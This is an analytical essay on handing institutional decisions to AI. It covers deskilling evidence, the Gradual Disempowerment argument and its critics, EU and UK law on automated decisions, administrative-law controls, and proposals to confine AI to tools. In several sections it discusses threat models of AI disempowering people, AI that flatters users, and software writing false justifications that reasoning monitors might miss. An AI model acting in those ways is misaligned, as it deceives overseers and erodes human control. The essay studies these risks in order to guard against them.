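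Four Polish clinics introduced such a system at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

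Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, although the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. The later months alone would suggest that the software added about three points, but the same doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because their unaided doctors had also become used to its help.

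Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who put it down partly to overreliance. That is plausible, but the study was observational. It did not randomly assign clinics to adopt AI, so other changes that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly and miss more, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took.

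The patients changed too. Adjusting for their age and sex made little difference, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was making doctors worse.

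A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Either change could be due to chance.

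The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make delegation easier to reverse. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss.

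*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) has the same difficulty. It followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half the examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline, but three years is also long enough for doctors to improve. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

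### Staff who never learned

All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to work without AI, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* raises the separate concern that trainees could come to depend on AI, which could hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

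For an institution this is probably the greater danger, because staff leave. Suppose a benefits agency automates decisions that 1,000 caseworkers used to make and moves the caseworkers to other duties. Each year 8% of them leave the agency without passing on what they know. After ten years about 430 people with experience deciding claims are left, and after thirty years about 80. If each of them can train one newcomer a year, and each newcomer can then do the same, the agency would need a little over a year to go from 430 back to 1,000, but more than three and a half years to get there from 80, with claims still arriving during that time.

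The usual remedy is practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. An agency could similarly give its staff a random 5% of claims to decide without software, which would also show how often they and the software disagree. But the Polish result suggests that this might not be enough, because those doctors still worked unaided in almost half of their examinations after AI arrived and, if the study is right, got worse anyway.

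Losing human skills may matter little if the software is good. Few people regret that clerks can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads. If the software has an ordinary defect, a government can buy another company's, which is cheaper than keeping a reserve of caseworkers. But switching suppliers doesn't help if every product has the same fault, or if voters decide they want a person to make the decision after all. A country that might one day want human judges back has to keep training some, though it can probably manage without people who know how to issue late-filing penalties by hand.

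### Whether people keep the leverage

Skilled people still need some way of getting the work back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their hold over institutions bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power and without anyone planning it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers.
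2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and competition pushes firms and states to use it.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and votes and purchases carry less weight.
4. Losses in the economy, in culture and in the state make one another worse.
5. Eventually people can no longer take the power back.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the economy. Pay accounts for about 60% of American national income and consumer spending for about 70%. People earn wages by producing things, and firms decide what to produce next based on how people spend those wages. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their influence over firms. A boycott can ruin a firm if the customers taking part account for 70% of its sales, but it is a nuisance if they account for 5%.

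Besides taxes, governments need people to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated forces would not face that risk. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain existing law.

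Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideas have always spread, but a community that adopted a ruinous one tended to fail, and the idea usually disappeared with it. If AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread however badly its human followers fared. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models adopt the same persona. The harm was small, and the case shows only that machines can help keep a cultural pattern going.

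A good deal of historical evidence supports the first step. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links states' need for educated workers and willing soldiers to the spread of schooling and political rights, and they point to South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education came before democracy. But being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what is needed. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no vote and risked death if they refused to work.

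People don't always have to be economically useful for a state to support them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. But pensioners vote, and younger people support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves, so we can't infer much from this about a country where hardly anyone works. The later steps are projections, because no society has yet been able to run without people. The paper gives reasons to expect these steps but no new data.

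### Oil states and the intelligence curse

The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other natural wealth instead of taxing its citizens. A government with large oil revenues can pay its army and its supporters whether or not most citizens are educated or productive, so it has less reason to invest in them, and people who pay little tax have less to bargain with. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, around the comparison with AI. They fear that AI will have the same effect on a larger scale, because companies and governments that earn their income from machines will have little reason to spend money on ordinary people.

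Political scientists disagree about how strong the original resource curse is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Its experience suggests that money that governments don't raise from their citizens does less damage when strong institutions are already in place, which is a reason to strengthen them before the money arrives.

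AI could be worse than oil in one respect, since even the richest oil state needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and AI could replace them. It could also be less dangerous, because it may be harder for one ruler to control. A ruler can put soldiers around an oilfield, but many companies in several countries build AI systems and compete to sell them. How well the comparison holds depends a lot on whether that competition lasts.

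### Separate delegations that fail together

Suppose a tax office, a pensions service and a benefits agency each automate their casework, and each plans to borrow trained staff from the other two in an emergency. An inspector who examines any one of these plans on its own will approve it, but once all three agencies have automated, none of them will have staff to lend.

The same thing can happen to leverage. A government that gets 60% of its revenue from wage taxes might consider 20 delegations, in public offices and private firms, each of which would lower that share by 2.5 percentage points. No single delegation would change the relationship between the government and the country's workers very much. After all 20, wage taxes would supply 10% of revenue, and ministers could wait out a general strike that would once have emptied the treasury.

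Safeguards can also depend on each other in a circle. A program that assesses tax returns may pass every test of whether people can check, direct and challenge it, because it is accurate, follows priorities set by parliament, has a named minister who answers for it and offers quick appeals. But the appeals go to a tribunal, the minister answers to parliament, and parliament listens to voters partly because the country needs them. If the tribunal later automates its rulings and members of parliament let software draft their questions, the tax program may be unchanged, but the protections that justified its approval will have mostly gone.

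Kulveit and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a remedy for one loss creates a problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages to AI, the state can support them from taxes on AI. They then depend on the state's payments, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI-made media similarly gives officials more power over what citizens read.

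A running total of what has been delegated to AI would help, much as fishing quotas cover the whole catch and not just each boat's share. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and its role in courts and policymaking. Those figures would show whether AI's role is growing, but nobody knows how high they can safely go, and the paper lists the location of any tipping point as an open question. A country that set a cautious limit might also fall behind one that didn't, so its government would face constant pressure to raise the limit.

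### Misaligned machines or powerful people

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that he calls very rough, is the most detailed critique. He thinks that in the convincing versions of the story, either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what people want, or a small group of people ends up with most of the power. He can imagine everyone losing power to well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

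Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves, he thinks the argument holds even without misalignment. A government's AI would then serve the government as an institution, which is not the same as serving the people in it, let alone the citizens. A co-author added that today's systems are not aligned, and that firms may keep using badly aligned ones if better-aligned ones cost more or perform worse.

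Davidson's ratio is a guess, as any other figure would be. His objection is a good one against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much weaker against the claim about reversibility, because he accepts that most people could lose their influence to the owners of capital and a few officials. A claimant who wants a human caseworker back is not much better off if forty people own the unresponsive system than if nobody does.

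He also challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, he writes, and well-aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Matthew Barnett's defence of voluntary transfer is a bolder version of this argument. Whether refusing would be a mistake depends heavily on whether people could later take control back. Suppose that a handover benefits a country by 10 units a year if the system serves people well and harms it by 300 a year if it doesn't, with a 5% chance of the bad case. Over 50 years, the average result is a gain of about 460 units if people can undo the handover after one bad year, and a loss of 275 if they can never undo it.

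### Whether dividends could replace wages

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose economic power when they lose their wages. Davidson replies that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, developers can make more copies until competition drives those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and a government could tax any wages above that cost at more than 50%. Owners could have AI invest for them, so they would not need to be clever to keep up.

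Taxation could prevent poverty even if AI abolished wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays out 60 of them in wages. If AI doubles output and abolishes wages, a 30% tax on the new total would raise 60 units, enough to replace the lost wages. But the people who receive the money might not be able to insist on it, because, unlike underpaid workers, they would have no work to withhold.

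Kulveit replies that property and taxation depend on a state to enforce them, so people would depend more on the state just as it came to need them less. Davidson objects that property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf notes that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That seems right, and it explains why the same loss would do more harm in a world without jobs.

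Alaska, to take a small example, has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans at least still had jobs and could vote against the governor.

Davidson's proposal would avoid an annual decision of this kind. The state would give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Taking away millions of individual holdings is harder than trimming a payment. Shares also usually carry votes, so citizens who held most of the shares in AI companies could in principle dismiss the directors. In practice, small investors tend to leave voting to their fund managers, who might well leave it to AI.

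### Whether anyone would be warned

Davidson still doubts that the few dozen people leading the top AI companies and governments would compete so hard that they all lost control, when they could make a deal. If their organizations have solved alignment, these leaders can ask truthful and extremely capable AI assistants where events are heading.

Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, whose nominal heads are often more like their servants. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a real say in what the customs were and could spend the proceeds, while the present king appears only in the organisation's name. Another participant objected that English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but it is poor evidence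 that rulers would fail to notice they were losing power.

People can also ignore warnings. One respondent asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now. The co-author suggested that some leaders would knowingly let their AI take over in a century if they could stay rich and powerful until then, and that others would have to do the same to compete. To make the best case against his own view, Davidson imagined customers who prefer AI that flatters them and companies that stop selling truthful AI because its warnings make them look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. The Robodebt scheme, which went ahead despite government lawyers' doubts, is a modest precedent.

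Davidson thinks preparing for a sudden seizure of power is urgent because it would leave no time to react. He would leave most work on a gradual loss of influence until later, when people could see it happening and study it with better evidence and better AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then the usual means of correcting course would no longer work. Caseworkers who can close a benefits office by striking this year may be unable to do so in ten years, when the evidence is available. Waiting is therefore most reasonable for expensive measures, such as giving every citizen a stake in AI companies. It is much less reasonable for keeping a trained reserve of staff or a public register of what each agency has delegated, because these cost little now and would be hard to rebuild once the people who knew the work had left.

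## Limits written into law

Few agencies will keep trained staff in reserve, or publish what they have delegated, unless the law requires it. Some existing laws on automated decisions apply because of how seriously a decision affects a person, others because of the field in which an organisation uses the software, and others because of the kind of power involved, such as whether an official would have had any discretion. A decision to stop someone's benefits can fall under all three kinds of law.

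### Decisions with serious effects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a city's software stops a woman's housing benefit because her bank balance looks too high, the decision has a legal effect because it removes an entitlement. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a covered decision, but the right would not extend to something as minor as a bad film recommendation.

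If a caseworker reads the bank statements and can continue the benefit, the decision isn't solely automated and the article doesn't apply. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, token involvement doesn't count, so the caseworker needs the authority and competence to change the result.

Solely automated decisions are lawful only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. The person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records, and these would affect most disability claims. The organisation must also tell the person that it automates the decision and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

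For governments, the most important exception in Article 22 of the GDPR is the one for decisions that a law authorises. A claimant seldom has a contract with a benefits agency, and her consent means little if refusing would leave her unable to pay the rent. Because of this exception, Article 22 doesn't reserve any set of decisions for humans. A parliament can let software stop housing benefits if it passes a law authorising this and adds the required safeguards. Passing a law is a modest requirement, but Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead without the legislation it needed.

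### When a score counts as a decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

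The CJEU held that calculating SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score had a significant effect. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

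In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. This is useful when most people don't appeal. SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but only under one of the article's exceptions, and the judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

Two later rulings extended the protection. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to software that the public employment service had developed to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. It sent the case back for a finding on how heavily advisers would rely on the result. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled for an Austrian customer after a phone company refused her a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit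 agency had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

### Attempts to loosen the rule

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The exceptions would become conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar complaint. The change to the contract exception would probably matter most in practice, because a customer can currently argue that automation was unnecessary if staff could have made the decision.

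As of late October 2026, Article 22 is unchanged, and the proposal has little visible support among the governments in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop it. The Council's June working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include it in a list of the remaining GDPR changes. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions.

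A June draft from a European Parliament committee largely preserves the safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the Commission's idea could still return. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament is not expected to settle its position until February 2027.

Britain has loosened its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant rules took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell the people affected, and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. An employer could let software reject applicants based on their exam grades, but would need a much stronger justification to let it use their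 medical records.

Britain's safeguards are similar to the EU's, but in the EU an organisation needs an exception before it automates decisions, whereas in Britain the main protection comes afterwards, when somebody objects. This works well for simple decisions that people can easily check. It protects people less when they never learn that the software was wrong, or don't have the time to prove it.

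California's September 2026 ban applies only to firing decisions made by AI alone. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to close a delivery rider's or driver's account. Such rules are clear because employers can easily tell when they are firing someone. But software can also push a worker to resign by cutting his shifts from 40 hours a week to four. The directive partly addresses this by also covering decisions that do equivalent harm.

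### Uses sorted by field

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

| Category | Examples | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone; some kinds of social scoring | February 2025 |
| High-risk, stand-alone | Helping judges apply the law to facts; deciding who gets benefits, public healthcare or credit | 2 December 2027 |
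| High-risk, in regulated products | Diagnostic software in medical devices that need outside approval | 2 August 2028 |
| The rest | Spam filters and most office software | Few or no duties |

The stand-alone rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the Council gave final approval to the delay, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). A European benefits agency that buys a high-risk system today therefore has more than a year before most of these duties apply.

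Nothing in the Act supports treating success in medicine as a reason to automate a ministry. A developer has to state the purpose of a high-risk system and show that the system meets the requirements for that purpose. A program approved for reading mammograms would have to go through this process again if someone wanted to use it to assess benefit claims. Moor similarly wanted separate evidence of competence for each kind of decision.

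Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. For certain face-recognition systems, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

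Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Nor does it require the organisation to prove that its reviewers catch mistakes, and experiments suggest they often miss them. An agency could arguably comply by having a few trained supervisors watch a system that settles 10,000 claims a day. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each claim, so the two laws limit automation more together than either does alone.

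The Act also has gaps. Its preamble states that the final decision in court must remain human, but the binding text doesn't ban automated judges outright and only puts software that assists judges in the high-risk category. The Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's income averaging either, because its definition of AI excludes simple programs that follow rules written entirely by people. Article 22 applies to any automated processing, however simple, so it could cover income averaging.

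### Decisions that call for discretion

In 1978, a year before Moor's paper, France passed a data protection law that barred judges from using an automated personality profile as the basis for a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour. This limit depends on what the court is doing, and it applies even if the profile is accurate.

Germany has applied a broader version to government offices since 2017. An authority may issue a fully automated decision if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. This closely matches Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards. For example, software may calculate a fixed fee but not decide whether a family's circumstances justify waiving it.

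A legislature can remove this limit by replacing officials' discretion with fixed rules. Suppose officials may waive a penalty for "good reason". Parliament could replace that phrase with a list of five accepted reasons, which software could then apply. Claimants might get quicker and more consistent decisions, but a woman who missed an appointment to attend her son's funeral would still be penalised if the list omitted funerals. Lawmakers who simplify a rule so that software can apply it should therefore count the people the old discretion helped.

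### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that have more expertise but may not share their aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the rules American lawmakers and courts use to control agencies could also control AI. He is writing about AI systems that help govern AI, for example by proposing when a company should test a model for dangerous abilities. His proposal is easier to assess in a more ordinary case, such as Congress letting software set how much a benefits agency deducts from people's weekly payments to recover past overpayments.

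Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court adopted this test in a 1928 case about tariffs and has applied it leniently. An instruction to recover debts "promptly without causing hardship" would very likely pass. But if a claimant owes $1,200 and receives $100 a week, a 5% deduction takes 240 weeks to clear the debt and a 40% deduction takes 30. The instruction leaves nearly all of the choice of rate to the software. Legislators who want to make that choice themselves need to set a range, such as 5% to 20%.

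The Court also requires Congress to be extremely clear when it delegates power over "major questions", meaning those of great importance. One person's deduction is not a major question. But if 500,000 people owe money and the software raises the average deduction from 8% to 18%, it takes another $5 million a week, or $260 million a year, from people on benefits, even though every deduction is still within the range. The law would therefore also need to limit the total change and send anything larger back to elected politicians.

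Agencies also have to give reasons. Judges often can't tell whether a technical decision is correct, but they can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it invented later. Caputo wants AI systems to meet the same standard. In this case, the record might have to show that the software took a claimant's rent into account before it doubled her deduction. He suggests that examining a model's internal workings, or monitoring the reasoning it writes out, could give courts more assurance than they now get from human agencies.

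Before adopting a rule, an American agency usually publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to the main ones. For example, benefit claimants might explain that a deduction comes out in the same week as their rent, which the agency's data may not show. But comments are easy to fake. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, and language models have since made convincing ones much easier to write.

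Within these bounds, Caputo would rely on expertise. If the software predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent better than caseworkers do, a judge has little reason to change its 12% deduction to 11%. But the meaning of "hardship" in the statute is a legal question. The Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies on such questions in 2024, and courts would have no more reason to defer to software.

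The proposal does quite well on this example, mainly because it makes legislators decide how much power they are giving away. It also allows for limits on delegation. Caputo thinks that people might have to design the most important rules themselves, or closely supervise any AI that designs them. Even when software does the research for a safety threshold, he thinks an accountable human may need to accept or reject the result, in which case the AI is only giving advice.

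### Where the comparison with an agency breaks down

The people in an agency can lose their jobs, testify before Congress or leak a document, and officials who lose in court usually have reasons to avoid losing again. Software has no job to lose, so the controls have to work on the people who run it, and the law needs to identify them. In Britain, for example, a computer has been able to decide social security claims since 1998, as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

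The duty to give reasons may also become a weaker constraint. An agency needs months to assemble a false justification for a major rule, and several people would have to keep quiet about it, whereas a language model can write one in seconds. Caputo's monitoring might catch this, but only if the reasoning people can read actually determined the result. But judges could test software's reasons by rerunning it with one fact changed, which they can't do with an official.

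Software can also change faster than an agency's rules. If each rule change needs 60 days for comments, an agency can make about six changes a year, while software that learns from new data might revise its deductions every night. The legislature would have to either freeze the system between reviews, losing some of its benefit, or allow changes that nobody outside the agency has examined.

Administrative law also relies on different people checking one another, and those checks are weaker if the agency, the claimant's lawyer and the judge's clerk all use the same company's model. Caputo acknowledges that administrative law is in upheaval and that many parts of it don't fit AI.

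### Advice that is always followed

Much of the law still depends on whether software decides or only advises. The SCHUFA judgment covers advice that lenders draw on strongly, but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it is unclear what "draws strongly" means in practice. How often a bank follows the score doesn't show how much the bank relies on it, since staff might have made many of the same decisions without it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their debts or low incomes, the score accounts for only five refusals. If they would have refused 30, it accounts for 65. The bank could estimate the score's effect by hiding it from staff in a random sample of cases.

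American judges have paid more attention to who formally holds power. In 2025, the Supreme Court heard a case about a private company that calculates figures used to set how much phone companies must pay into a subsidy fund. The challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission routinely approved these figures. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company was subordinate to the commission and the commission kept the final say. A government agency that always accepted a program's advice could make much the same defence, at least under this part of American law.

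A legislature can remove the need to prove how much a manager relied on software by explicitly covering decisions that software only supports. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, notes that the Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support. But software supports almost every decision in a modern office, so a general law of this kind could produce far more reviews than an agency could do properly.

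### Rules instead of cases

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions about individuals. If software recommends that an agency recover all debts at 20%, and officials adopt the rule and apply it by hand, no individual decision is solely automated. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly cover the recommendation either, because it isn't about a particular person. For similar reasons, neither law does much to restrict software that designs a tax schedule or recommends an interest rate, although these choices affect far more people than any single benefit decision.

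Caputo's proposal is most useful here because American administrative law was designed partly to control how agencies make rules. An agency that wanted to adopt the software's 20% rule could be required to publish the data and assumptions behind it, answer objections, and name an official who can defend it in court.

These procedures wouldn't bind a legislature. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write new laws and revise existing ones. If a parliament passed a bill drafted this way, it would have full legal authority even if most members had read only the software's summary of it.

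## Proposals to confine AI to bounded tasks

Most laws on automation let companies build any system and restrict what people may use it for. Some researchers would restrict the systems themselves. If companies sold only systems too limited to replace a ministry's staff, officials couldn't hand the tax code to one, and inspectors would have much less to watch.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed proposal of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He asks governments to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly everything. Companies could keep building what he calls tool AI, which does limited tasks under human direction.

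### Where three properties meet

Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy.** The system can carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight.
- **Generality.** It can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for.
- **Intelligence.** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system.

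AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, and it takes no actions. A self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow. By Aguirre's standards, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was general but neither autonomous nor expert. He argues that a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence could replace a person outright, and that people could not control one far beyond human ability because they could not understand or predict it. He expects serious harm even if such systems obey their owners, because a few companies or governments would then hold power that is now spread among millions of workers.

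Tool AI can have one or two of these properties, with more safeguards if it has two. Aguirre wants people to keep making the important decisions, and he wants developers to guarantee the limits of whatever a system does alone. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply some of these guarantees, such as a proof that a person can always shut a program down. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would cover only the program. A benefits agency with no caseworkers left might be unwilling to shut its program down because no one could take over the work.

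Robodebt would not have triggered any checks under this scheme, because averaging incomes takes no autonomy, generality or intelligence in Aguirre's sense. He is aware of this gap. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, lists judicial and life-and-death decisions among those that may be inappropriate to automate, and leaves them to existing law, extended where needed. A limit on AI systems would therefore have to work alongside limits on which decisions can be automated.

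### Caps, licences and liability

Aguirre would first require companies to report how much computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He would then cap the total computation used to produce any AI output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and limit a system's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second, which he equates to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a company trained a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training would count toward the small model's total, so the company couldn't use the small model to evade the cap.

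The rules for systems below the caps would depend on how many of the three properties each system has. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case |
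| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

So Aguirre's rules would allow AGI in principle, but only with guarantees that no developer can give today.

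Regulation takes time (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect), so Aguirre would change liability law first. Someone injured by a product often has to show that a particular company was careless. For systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, Aguirre would make the companies responsible pay whether or not they were careless, and let the victim claim the full amount from any of them. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid these rules by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, which would give them a reason to build tools.

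Liability is least effective at deterring the greatest damage, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most 5% of it. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm and wants it mainly as a stopgap until regulators have the power to refuse a licence.

He has since returned to the subject in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, the series also covers how companies compete for people's attention and emotional attachment. It still calls for purpose-built tools under human control, with liability and international cooperation.

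### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would remove autonomy from AI and keep the other two properties. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals and takes no actions. That June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data and give each a probability. Another part would answer questions by taking all the theories into account. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 70% and implies that 2% of patients will suffer liver damage, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies 20%. The system would estimate the risk as 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 2%, and a regulator might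 approve a trial that it should have stopped.

Bengio proposes using Scientist AI to help human researchers, and also as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. Choosing the threshold is hard because small risks add up over many actions. If agents take 100 million actions a day and the guardrail allows anything with a risk below one in a million, as many as 100 harmful actions a day could get through even if every estimate is correct.

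The design assumes that training will produce accurate probabilities even for questions nobody has been able to check, where a confident mistake would do the most damage. It also assumes that training won't accidentally give the system goals, even though a system that learns to predict people must learn a lot about how people pursue goals.

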